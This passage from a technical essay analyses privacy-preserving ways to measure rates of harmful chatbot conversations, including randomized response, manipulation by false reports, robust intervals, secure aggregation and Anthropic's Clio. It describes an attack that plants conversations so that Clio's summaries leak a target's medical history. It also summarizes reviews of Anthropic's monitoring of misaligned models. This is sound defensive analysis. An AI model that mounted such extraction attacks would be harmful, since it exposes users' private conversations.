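With exact flags, a no from an unharmed user is true and subtracts nothing from the estimated harm rate. Randomization therefore gives anyone who wants harm to look rare a new way to lower the estimate, and stronger privacy increases the effect.

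Suppose the true rate is 0.15% and 1% of devices always send "no". At ε = 2, the estimate falls by 0.16 percentage points, to just below zero. Collecting more reports makes the range more likely to miss the true rate, because the bias stays the same while the range narrows. With Theorem 9 tuned for a million reports, the range misses the true rate about one time in six at the millionth report, half the time at 1.6 million, and about 95% of the time at three million. By then the range typically runs from zero to 0.11%, which looks precise and reassuring but is too low.

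Exaggerating harm is easier than hiding it, because a device that always sends yes raises the estimate e^ε times as much as a device that always sends no lowers it. If 1% of devices always sent yes, the estimate would rise from 0.15% to about 1.3%, and the same range would start to exclude the true rate after only about 60,000 reports.

Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, compare lying with tampering for the preference labels that developers use to train language models. If a share α of labels is falsified before the noise is added, the extra error is of order α. If they are falsified afterward, it is of order α/r. At ε = 2, α/r is only 31% larger than α, but this understates how much more tampering helps someone who wants to hide harm. If a random 1% of users never flag anything but leave their software alone, an estimated harm rate of 0.15% falls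 by 0.0015 percentage points. If their devices always send "no", the estimate falls by about 100 times as much.

### Why a better protocol doesn't help

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that this weakness isn't peculiar to Warner's method. Suppose m of n users are dishonest and the collector wants the average of everyone's yes-or-no answers. No locally private protocol can guarantee an error below the order of

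1/(ε√n) + m/(εn).

The first term is the error that privacy ordinarily adds, and it shrinks as reports accumulate, while the second stays the same because it depends only on the dishonest share. The theorem covers non-interactive protocols, in which each device sends one message without first communicating with the collector.

Intuitively, privacy makes each message nearly independent of the true answer, so a large change in the answers causes only a small change in the messages. The collector therefore has to treat small changes in the messages as evidence of large changes in the answers. An attacker who slightly changes the messages can then shift the collector's estimate by a large amount.

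The proof's first step reduces every such protocol to randomized response. Any ε-private message about a yes-or-no answer can be produced by randomizing the answer with Warner's method and then processing the result without using the true answer again. An attacker can apply the same processing to a fake randomized answer, so an attack on randomized response also works against every other such protocol.

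The second step is the attack, which is very simple: choose m users at random and have them all send yes. Cheu and colleagues compare two situations. In one, half the population has the trait and the attack takes place. In the other, everyone is honest and the share with the trait is higher than one half by

[m/n + √(2 log 6/n)] / (2r).

The distributions of the number of yeses in the two cases overlap, so the collector can't reliably tell the cases apart. Whatever method it uses, in at least one case it has a probability of at least 1/78 of being wrong by at least half that gap. The proof needs at least 931 users, of whom no more than an eighth are dishonest. With a million reports at ε = 2 and 1% of users dishonest, half the gap is 0.39 percentage points.

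A probability of 1/78 is small, and the proof assumes a common trait. For rare flags, a direct calculation gives a stronger result. Suppose no conversation is flagged, and each device independently has a 1% chance of being one that always sends yes. At ε = 2 the probability of a yes is then

0.99 × 11.92% + 1% = 12.80%.

Honest devices with a flag rate of 1.16% would send yes with the same probability. The two streams of reports are statistically identical, so no analysis could tell them apart, however long the collector waited.

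Randomized response is close to the best a private protocol can do here. Cheu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on its error, which for flags is Hoeffding's half-width plus m/(nr). In the example with 1% of users dishonest, that comes to about 1.5 points.

The choice of protocol matters more when a regulator tracks several harms. Cheu and colleagues show that assigning each device at random to one harm, the more efficient design described earlier, also resists manipulation about as well as possible. If 1% of devices always send yes, each of 13 estimates rises by about 1.2 points at ε = 2. If each device instead reported on all 13 harms and divided ε among them, each estimate would rise by 7 points. Random assignment limits manipulation this way only if attackers can't choose their harm. If the dishonest 1% all reported on the same harm, that estimate would rise by about 15 points.

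### Who would send false reports?

A rival company would want the model to look harmful, and protesters might too. Protesters could organize openly and all report on the day of a release. Neither needs to modify the software, because a false tap on "harmful" already adds one flag on average, and tampering at ε = 2 raises that only to 1.16.

Users who fear exposure would push the estimate down. Like the survey respondents studied by John and colleagues, they may worry that a yes produced by chance will look like a confession, and some might install a version of the app that never sends a yes. Their reports bias the estimate just as sabotage would, even though they don't mean to mislead anyone about the model.

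The developer has the strongest motive to make harm look rare, particularly if a high flag rate could force it to withdraw a product. It also writes the software that flips the coins, so it could lower the estimate without recruiting anyone to send false reports. At ε = 2, if the random answers were yes 49.5% of the time instead of 50%, the estimate would fall by 0.16 percentage points, enough to hide a rate of 0.15%. An auditor testing a device with no flag would see 11.80% yeses instead of 11.92%, and would need about 280,000 test reports for an even chance of finding the difference statistically significant.

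### Widening the bound

The simplest reply is to assume that at most a share γ of devices is dishonest and widen the range to allow for it. If the original range for the flag rate runs from L to U, the rate among honest devices lies between

[L − γ(1 + r)/(2r)] / (1 − γ) and [U + γ(1 − r)/(2r)] / (1 − γ).

This range is continuously valid provided the dishonest share of the reports so far never exceeds γ. It holds even if the dishonest devices coordinate and react to earlier reports, because the honest devices' coins stay fair whatever the others do.

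With a million reports at ε = 2, an estimate of 0.15% and γ = 1%, the range for the honest rate is zero to 0.51%, compared with zero to 0.35% before the correction. With unlimited reports, it would still be zero to 0.31%.

The upper bound remains useful, but the lower bound can rarely trigger an alarm. To conclude that the honest rate was above a limit of 0.20%, the collector would need an estimate above 1.35%, even with unlimited reports. The collector could detect the doubling from 0.15% to 0.30% only by assuming that fewer than about 0.09% of devices were dishonest.

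Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, build the allowance into the betting game. They believe theirs are the first confidence sequences designed to withstand corrupted data. For data between 0 and 1, the gambler's wealth after n reports is

∏ [1 + λ_i(Z_i − q) − γ|λ_i|],

where q is the probability of a yes from an honest device. The last term is an insurance premium. Corruption can change the chance of a yes by at most γ, so the premium covers anything the gambler could gain from it, and Ville's inequality applies as usual. The premium also prevents the range for q from shrinking below about γ on either side of the estimate. For the flag rate at ε = 2 and γ = 1%, that is 1.3 points each way.

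The upper allowance is much larger than in the simple correction because Wang and Ramdas allow stronger corruption, which can turn selected yeses into noes. If dishonest devices instead replace honest ones at random, a premium of γq is enough when the gambler bets on noes. At ε = 2 this is about an eighth of the full premium, and it brings the upper allowance back to 0.16 points.

Their method assumes that the true rate is constant and that no report's chance of being corrupted exceeds a set limit. An organized campaign could easily exceed that limit. In the design where each of a million devices reports in one random week a year, 10,000 dishonest devices would send 1% of the year's reports. If they ignored their assigned weeks and all reported in the same week, just after a release, they would send about a third of that week's reports. The collector should therefore assign each device's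 week itself and reject reports that arrive outside it.

### When nobody knows the dishonest share

Both corrections require a value for γ, which can't be determined from the reports. Wang and Ramdas left open whether a robust interval needs that value. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, showed that it doesn't when the measurements are normally distributed. But when γ is unknown, reaching the same precision as when it is known takes exponentially more data, even if all the data are clean.

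With yes-or-no data, extra observations may not help at all. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a sequence that is 10% yeses. The answers could all be honest and the true rate 10%, or the true rate could be zero and a tenth of the answers false yeses. Any valid interval has to include both rates, so it is at least ten percentage points wide at every sample size.

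Cheu, Smith and Ullman also find an exception that looks promising for rare harms. If nearly all the answers are no, the true rate must be close to zero, because otherwise the honest majority would have produced more yeses. The collector doesn't need to know the dishonest share, only that it is below some generous limit. For example, if at most 10% of users are dishonest and 0.15% of a very large number of exact flags are yes, the rate among honest users can't exceed 0.15%/0.9, or about 0.17%.

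Randomization removes most of that advantage, because the reports are no longer nearly all noes. Some are now yes by chance, to protect users' privacy, and dishonest users can hide real flags by reporting no in place of those chance yeses. With the same 10% limit and an estimate of 0.15%, the upper bound is 1.9% at ε = 2 and 6.6% at ε = 1.

### Looking for dishonest devices

The collector can catch careless attackers, for example with the check suggested earlier for faulty coins, which randomly assigns each device one of two truth probabilities. If 1% of devices always send no, the estimate falls by 0.16 percentage points in the group at ε = 2 and by 0.58 in the group at ε = 1. With about 230,000 reports in each group, the collector would have an even chance of finding a significant difference. It could then use the size of that difference to correct the estimate, so that an always-no device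 would count as an ordinary unflagged one, though an always-yes device would still count as flagged.

An attacker who knows about the check can defeat it. A device that never sent yes at ε = 2 but sent it 20% of the time at ε = 1 would lower both estimates by the same amount. A developer who writes the software would know which group each device was in.

Overdoing the attack can also reveal it. If the whole confidence range for the flag rate lies below zero, either the collector has been very unlucky or something is suppressing yes answers.

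Researchers have had more success detecting fake reports when the data have many categories, such as which of 1,000 words someone typed. One report can then support many categories, and fake reports designed to promote particular ones tend to resemble each other. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2019), detection removed almost all the effect of an attack that promoted ten items together, although other attacks still worked. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues raised the usual accuracy score for identifying fake users, where 1 is perfect, from about 0.3 to 0.8 in most of their tests of one such attack. They also describe attackers who lie about their data but follow the protocol, so they look just like honest users.

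A collector can look for suspicious patterns when a device sends several reports, but not when it sends a single yes or no. If each device reports in four weeks at ε = 2, an honest device with nothing to flag sends four yeses only about once in 5,000 cases, so four yeses are suspicious. But an honest device whose user has harmful conversations every week sends four yeses 60% of the time. Discarding all devices that send four yeses would therefore remove many of the users the collector most needs to count. Devices that always report no are even harder to pick out, since 60% of honest devices with nothing to flag also send four noes.

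### Checking the software and the people

Cheu and colleagues recommend enforcing honest randomization where manipulation is a concern, for instance by *software attestation*. A secure chip in the device signs a statement identifying the running program, and the collector accepts reports only from an approved version. They also recommend cryptographic methods of combining reports. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) describes a system that uses trusted processors and, like attestation, lets attackers falsify only their data, not the noisy reports.

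Attestation would help most against people who want to hide harm, because an unharmed user with approved software could no longer subtract anything from the count. Someone who wanted to exaggerate harm could still tap "harmful" every time, and would lose only the extra 0.16 that tampering adds.

It relies on the chip being secure and its manufacturer being honest. It also shows only that the approved program is running, so somebody independent of the developer has to inspect that program, including the part that generates random numbers. The program that sets the flag needs the same scrutiny, because a classifier that failed to flag some harms would lower the flag rate even if the randomization were correct.

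Identity checks make it harder for one person to pose as many. The collector might require a verified account or a registered device and accept only the permitted number of reports from each. This assumes that identities are hard to fake, buy or steal. Someone must also keep a list of participants, although the list need not include their flags.

An attacker needs more accounts when invitations are random. To control 1% of a volunteer panel of 50,000, a rival needs 500 accounts. If the collector instead invites devices at random from ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the rival needs about nine million accounts to control the same share of those invited. Identity checks don't protect against a dishonest developer, whose software runs on every genuine device.

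### Paying for honest reports

Economists have tried to design payments that reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. In *peer prediction*, a person's payment depends on how well their answer predicts other people's. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) presents such a scheme for people who also care about privacy. The scheme pays each participant according to their own answer and a noisy average of everyone's. Honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest.

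Someone who has just had a harmful conversation has reason to think such conversations are fairly common and might guess a rate of 0.3%, while someone who hasn't might guess 0.1%. In a simplified version for harm flags, the collector could pay a dollar more for a yes than for a no if the rate among other users turned out to be 0.3%, and a dollar less if it was 0.1%, with the difference varying linearly with the rate. Each person would then expect to earn more by answering truthfully.

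The example also shows that the incentive is fragile. Someone who had read that the rate was 0.3% would gain by saying yes whatever had happened to them. If everyone else said yes, the remaining person would do best by saying yes too, so everyone saying yes regardless of the truth would also be an equilibrium.

Ghosh and colleagues assume that the surveyor knows how people's beliefs depend on their own answers, and has a rough upper limit on how much most of them value their privacy. Under a more specific model of how people value privacy, the total payment needed falls towards zero as the number of participants grows. They also assume that participants trust the surveyor with their true answers, but local differential privacy is meant to avoid the need for that trust. The collector could base payments on the randomized reports instead, but at ε = 2 this would reduce the reward for honesty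 by about a quarter.

*A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (2023) describes a scheme in which people add noise to their own data. The scheme penalizes a participant who reports 1 if the others' reports indicate 0. That may suit a question with one correct answer for everyone, such as whether a product is defective. For a rare harm, other people's reports would nearly always indicate "no harm", so the scheme would penalize the users whose reports matter most.

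All these schemes assume that people care mainly about the payment and their own privacy. A rival or a developer with a product at stake could gain far more from a false estimate than from any plausible payment. Payments would also give strangers a new reason to register fake devices, so the collector would need the identity checks as well.

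## Counting through an aggregator, from Anthropic's Clio to secure shuffling

Because every device adds its own noise, counting rare harms takes many reports, and false reports can easily hide them. If users trust someone to hold or combine their true flags, the collector can publish a much more accurate rate. Several companies already count what people do with chatbots this way.

### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. A language model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wanted. Software groups similar answers, and a second model writes a title and a short summary for each group. Staff see only the summaries and the number of conversations in each group. One example run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

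Clio can find problems that nobody thought to look for, whereas a yes-or-no monitor counts only predefined harms. For example, Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts trying to produce spam for search engines.

Clio protects privacy in four ways. The first model leaves private details out of its answers, and Clio then drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. The second model also leaves out private details, and another model removes any summary that still contains some. Anthropic checked these protections on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries.

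However, Clio has no ε because, as Tamkin and colleagues explain, formal guarantees are hard to apply to rich text descriptions. Its privacy protection depends on how well the models follow their instructions, so nobody can calculate how much a summary might reveal about one unusual conversation.

### Testing summaries for leaks

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested a simpler system of the same general type. He planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then grouped and summarized the conversations. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. After he dropped groups of fewer than 25 conversations and redacted the rest, none appeared, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

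Neither result transfers directly to Clio. Its models are instructed to omit identifying details, so it should leak less than a system that quotes users. But Mehta's redaction software searched for strings resembling the planted ones, which made the perfect score easier to achieve. The software would have missed a description that identified someone without a name or number.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations designed to make it reveal what a particular person had discussed. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of their synthetic target chats, and were almost always right when they claimed to have found it. The model that checks summaries for private information missed major leaks.

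Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on the real system. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) points out that the planted conversations and the target's conversation would all have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included.

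Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from published summaries, and they couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't test an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers who help design a study would know when and how to plant them. The attack looks unlikely to succeed against a randomly chosen user, but without a formal guarantee its probability is a matter of judgement.

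### Summaries with a privacy guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a similar system at Google that uses central differential privacy. Urania groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm and adds noise to the size of each group. For each conversation in a sample from the group, a model chooses at most five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the summary from only the most common keywords. Since that second model never receives a conversation, an instruction planted in one can't make it repeat the text. The privacy guarantee covers only the published summaries, so users still have to trust Google with their conversations.

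*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions an analyst wants to answer and produces an artificial table of conversations whose statistics roughly match those of the real ones. On one public collection of chats, its answers were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those from the best earlier private method. When such systems discover categories from the data, they publish only those whose noisy counts pass a threshold, so they can miss a rare harm. SHIP uses a language model to suggest categories that may be missing. For a harm defined in advance, the trusted party can avoid the problem by publishing the noisy count even if it is close to zero.

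Google has used Urania to answer yes-or-no questions about real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. It reports rates for 21 features, such as whether a request involved people, with a total ε of at most 0.04. With local randomization at that ε, an estimate of just one of these rates would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, even with 2.1 million reports.

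Random sampling helps to keep ε small. If each conversation enters the sample with probability p and the analysis of the sample has privacy parameter ε₀, the overall value is

ε = log(1 + p(e^ε₀ − 1)).

For example, if p were 1%, an ε₀ of 1.6 would give an ε of about 0.04. This works only if nobody outside knows which conversations are in the sample. Tucker-Ray and colleagues protect each conversation rather than each user, so someone with 100 conversations could have a total ε of 4.

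### Adding noise once

A trusted party can publish a private flag rate by adding up the true flags and adding one random number to the total. One flag can change the total by at most one, so drawing the random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε makes any published total at most e^ε times as likely with that flag as without it. This noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε flags.

With a million flags and ε = 1, that is about 1.4 flags, or 0.00014 percentage points. For randomized response, the coin term at ε = 1 is 0.92, so the noise has a standard deviation of

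√(0.92/1,000,000) = 0.00096,

or about 0.096 points, nearly 700 times as much. Randomized response would need about 460 billion reports to match the central noise on one million.

Sampling error limits how much of this advantage a collector can use. If the flag rate is 0.1%, a million conversations give a sampling error of about 0.003 percentage points, more than 20 times the central noise. The next table applies both methods to the rates of distress and model failure from the earlier examples, for a single planned look at ε = 1.

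| Rate to estimate | Exact flags | Central noise | Randomized response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% ± 0.05 points | 23,000 | 24,000 | 14 million |
| 0.015% ± 0.005 points | 230,000 | 240,000 | 1.4 billion |

A service with a million weekly users could estimate the rarer rate in a week under central privacy, but with randomized response even ChatGPT would need more than a week.

A party that holds the transcripts can also use a better classifier than a phone can run, and can apply improved classifiers to old conversations. This needn't be very expensive, since Akpinar and colleagues found that screening one public collection with their lightweight classifier cut calls to the large model by 97%. But removing the privacy noise doesn't correct the classifier's errors.

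### Publishing every day

Once a device has randomized its report, the collector can reuse it any number of times without revealing more about the user. Under central privacy, however, each new figure is another release based on the true flags.

Suppose the trusted party publishes the running total every day for a year. A flag from the first day affects all 365 totals, so if the party adds fresh noise to each total, it has to divide ε among them. With a total ε of 1, each day's total has an ε of 1/365, and its noise has a standard deviation of about 520 flags.

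Publishing each day's count separately at ε = 1 uses much less of the privacy budget, because each flag affects only one day's count and its total ε for the year stays at 1. Anyone can then add up the daily counts, and after a year the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √(2 × 365), or about 27 flags.

For more frequent updates, the party can publish noisy counts for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on time periods, and build each running total from as few blocks as possible. If it published every minute for a year, each flag would fall in 20 blocks, so each block would get an ε of 1/20. No running total would need more than 19 blocks, so the noise's standard deviation would be at most about 120 flags. Adding up a year of separate one-minute counts would give a standard deviation of about 1,000.

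Daily counts also allow a continuously valid range for the realized rate, because the only uncertainty is the known noise. As in the earlier design for stored answers, the collector can give day d an error risk of 5%/(d(d + 1)). On day 365, the range's half-width is about 140 flags. With a million conversations that year, that is 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for Theorem 9 of Waudby-Smith and colleagues at the same ε.

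These figures assume a privacy guarantee that covers a single flag rather than everything a user flags in a year. Suppose a million users contribute weekly and the trusted party limits each user's total ε for the year to 2 by giving each weekly count an ε of 2/52. The noise in the yearly average still has a standard deviation of about 0.0005 percentage points. When devices divided the same ε among 52 randomized reports, the half-width was 1.09 points.

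### Private bets

A trusted party may want to publish how strong the evidence is that a limit has been exceeded, without publishing the counts. It can use an *e-value*, a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most one if the hypothesis being tested is true. The gambler's wealth in the earlier betting games is an e-value. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

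Suppose the hypothesis is a flag rate of 0.2% and the gambler bets on 0.3%. A flagged conversation multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, and an unflagged one multiplies it by 0.999. If the exact wealth were published, someone who knew the rest of the data could therefore work out whether a given conversation was flagged.

*Differentially Private E-Values* hides individual flags by multiplying the wealth by a random factor, e^(−ξ). The paper shifts the noise ξ upward, which lowers the wealth just enough for this factor to average one. If ξ were centred on zero, the factor would average more than one, and the result might no longer be a valid e-value.

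In the example, one conversation changes the logarithm of the wealth by at most log 1.5, or about 0.41. At ε = 1, the trusted party can draw ξ from a Laplace distribution with scale b = 0.41 and centre

−log(1 − b²) ≈ 0.18.

The private e-value's logarithm is then 0.18 lower on average. If the true flag rate is 0.3%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.00022 per conversation. The wealth therefore takes about 13,800 conversations to reach 20, and privacy adds about 830 more. A comparable test on randomized reports at ε = 1 would need about 5.5 million conversations.

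The party can publish again after each new batch of conversations by multiplying the new batch's private e-value by the earlier result. Each conversation belongs to only one batch, so its ε doesn't accumulate across batches. But every batch incurs the 0.18 penalty, so a batch of fewer than about 830 conversations would reduce the evidence on average. A service with 10,000 conversations a day could publish daily and lose little evidence, while one with 500 would do better to combine several days into each batch.

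*Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* works out the fastest growth that any method can achieve under central privacy. For flags, with a hypothesized rate p and a true rate q, the limit per conversation is

min over q′ of [KL(q′, p) + ε|q′ − q|],

where KL(q′, p) = q′ log(q′/p) + (1 − q′) log((1 − q′)/(1 − p)) is the best possible growth with exact flags if the true rate is q′. For p = 0.2% and q = 0.3%, the minimum is at q′ = q whenever ε is above about 0.41. With enough data, privacy then costs nothing in the rate of growth. At ε = 0.1, growth falls to about 41% of the rate with exact flags, so the test needs about 2.4 times as much data.

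The same paper proves a lower bound on how long any such private test must run, on average, before stopping. The paper's algorithm comes within a constant factor of that bound for all stopping times above a minimum the analyst chooses. In experiments, the algorithm consistently stopped earlier than DP-SPRT, a recent private version of a classic sequential test that compares two hypotheses.

These optimal results also cover only a choice between two exactly specified hypotheses, but a harm monitor has to consider a range of possible rates. The researchers expect their ideas could help with confidence sequences under central privacy, but haven't yet developed them. For simple flags, a collector can already use the noisy daily counts.

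### Splitting the trust

Secure aggregation gives the collector a total without letting any single party see a flag. In one version, each device splits its flag into two random-looking numbers and sends them to servers run by different organizations. With three-digit numbers, a flag of 1 might become 734 and 267, which add up to 1,001, or 1 if we ignore the thousands. Another device might split a 0 into 215 and 785. The servers' totals are then 949 and 1,052, which add up to 2,001, so one of the two flags was a 1. Neither server can learn anything about a flag from its own number.

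A shuffler instead receives encrypted reports, removes anything that identifies the sender, and passes them on in random order for the collector to decrypt. For yes-or-no reports, the collector learns the same thing from both methods, since a shuffled list of yeses and noes reveals only how many there are of each.

The total still needs noise, because a collector who knew everyone else's flags could subtract them. The devices can provide this noise if each one occasionally replaces its flag with a random yes or no. Among a million devices, about 200 random answers in total are enough for ε = 1. Changing one flag shifts the total by one, which changes the probability of the observed total by more than a factor of e only if at least about 73% of the random answers are the same. The chance of that is less than one in a billion, but the guarantee has to allow for it.

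Each device then sends its true flag 99.98% of the time. The noise has a standard deviation of about ten flags, or 0.001 percentage points. This is seven times the central noise but about a hundredth of the noise from randomized response. A false no also subtracts almost nothing from the estimate.

If the shuffler and the collector collude, though, they can link reports to devices. Each report on its own has an ε of about 9.2, so if one conversation in 1,000 carries a flag, a yes from a known device would be right 91% of the time. Devices could add more noise to reduce this risk. With a local ε of 4, the standard deviation rises to 0.014 points, but users keep that protection even if the two collude. If they don't collude, the collector sees reports with an ε of only about 0.06.

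The noise also depends on other people's devices. A collector who filled a batch with fake devices and one real user could subtract the fake reports and recover that user's barely randomized answer. Someone independent of the collector therefore has to check who takes part.

Google has developed systems that rely partly on *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*). Google uses this technology to study generative AI features on people's devices (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). In an example from conference slides published by USENIX in 2026, a language model inside the hardware sorts transcripts by topic, and the system releases only noisy counts. Neither the analyst nor the company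 operating the system can see the transcripts. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* combines this kind of hardware with secure aggregation, so that a failure of one doesn't immediately expose the data.

### What an outsider can check

A privacy guarantee doesn't show that a count is right. Urania's theorem would still hold if its model put every harmful conversation in the wrong group. Under central privacy, an outsider who receives only the noisy rate has to trust the developer's classifier, choice of conversations and arithmetic.

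In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ask their own questions through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only aggregated results. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), labelling errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

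Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because its wording had probably misled the model. It also strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harms from questions that don't let Claude answer "no issues", because Claude will then find something to criticize even in an ordinary conversation.

Anthropic's staff also reviewed the results and redacted or removed groups covering about 3% to 4% of conversations in each study. They removed descriptions of how people had got around Claude's safeguards and told the researchers why. The researchers could publish unfavourable findings, but they couldn't check what was missing. If a harm occurs in 0.15% of conversations, the missing groups could contain every case.

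METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much an outsider's access can vary. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. However, examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had read the internal report but had no wider access to the company's data. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions.

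METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither review covered how often Claude harms its users. But the second shows that outsiders who see the underlying evidence may not fully accept a developer's assessment, and the same could happen with a harm rate that the developer calculates itself.

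The next table compares what users and outsiders must trust under each scheme. The noise figures are standard deviations for a million flags at ε = 1.

| Scheme | Who could learn a user's flag? | Noise (percentage points) | What can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | The developer, and possibly a reader of the summaries | No formal guarantee | Whether published summaries leak |
| Central noise | The trusted party | 0.00014 | Little without access to the data |
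| Central noise in sealed hardware | Nobody, if the hardware is secure | 0.00014 | Which program ran |
| Shuffling or secure aggregation | The separate parties, if they collude | 0.001 | The total, if the outsider runs one of the servers |
| Randomized response | Nobody outside the device | 0.096 | The whole calculation, if the outsider receives the reports |

In every scheme, an outsider also needs to know that the flags being counted are accurate and complete. Sealed hardware can prove that the right program counted the flags, but not that the developer supplied every conversation. Sending data straight from users' devices to the hardware reduces that problem, though someone still has to inspect the software on those devices.

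### When local randomization is worth its cost

Local randomization is the only one of these schemes that needs no trusted party to protect the flag once it leaves the device. If hackers steal the collector's database, a court demands it or a new owner changes the privacy policy, the database still won't contain the true flags. The protection doesn't depend on a secure chip, on separate companies not colluding or on the honesty of other participants.

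A developer that already stores the transcripts gains little from this, because it would get a far better estimate by counting the exact flags and adding central noise before publishing the rate.

The two approaches can also be combined. A developer could publish a precise rate with central noise, while an auditor checked it by collecting randomized reports from a random sample of the same users. With a million reports at ε = 2, the interval from Theorem 9 has a half-width of about 0.20 percentage points, so the auditor could typically show that a claimed flag rate of 0.05% was too low only if the true rate was above about 0.25%. The check would miss small errors but would catch a developer that left a large problem out of its own count, provided the software on users' devices worked as specified.
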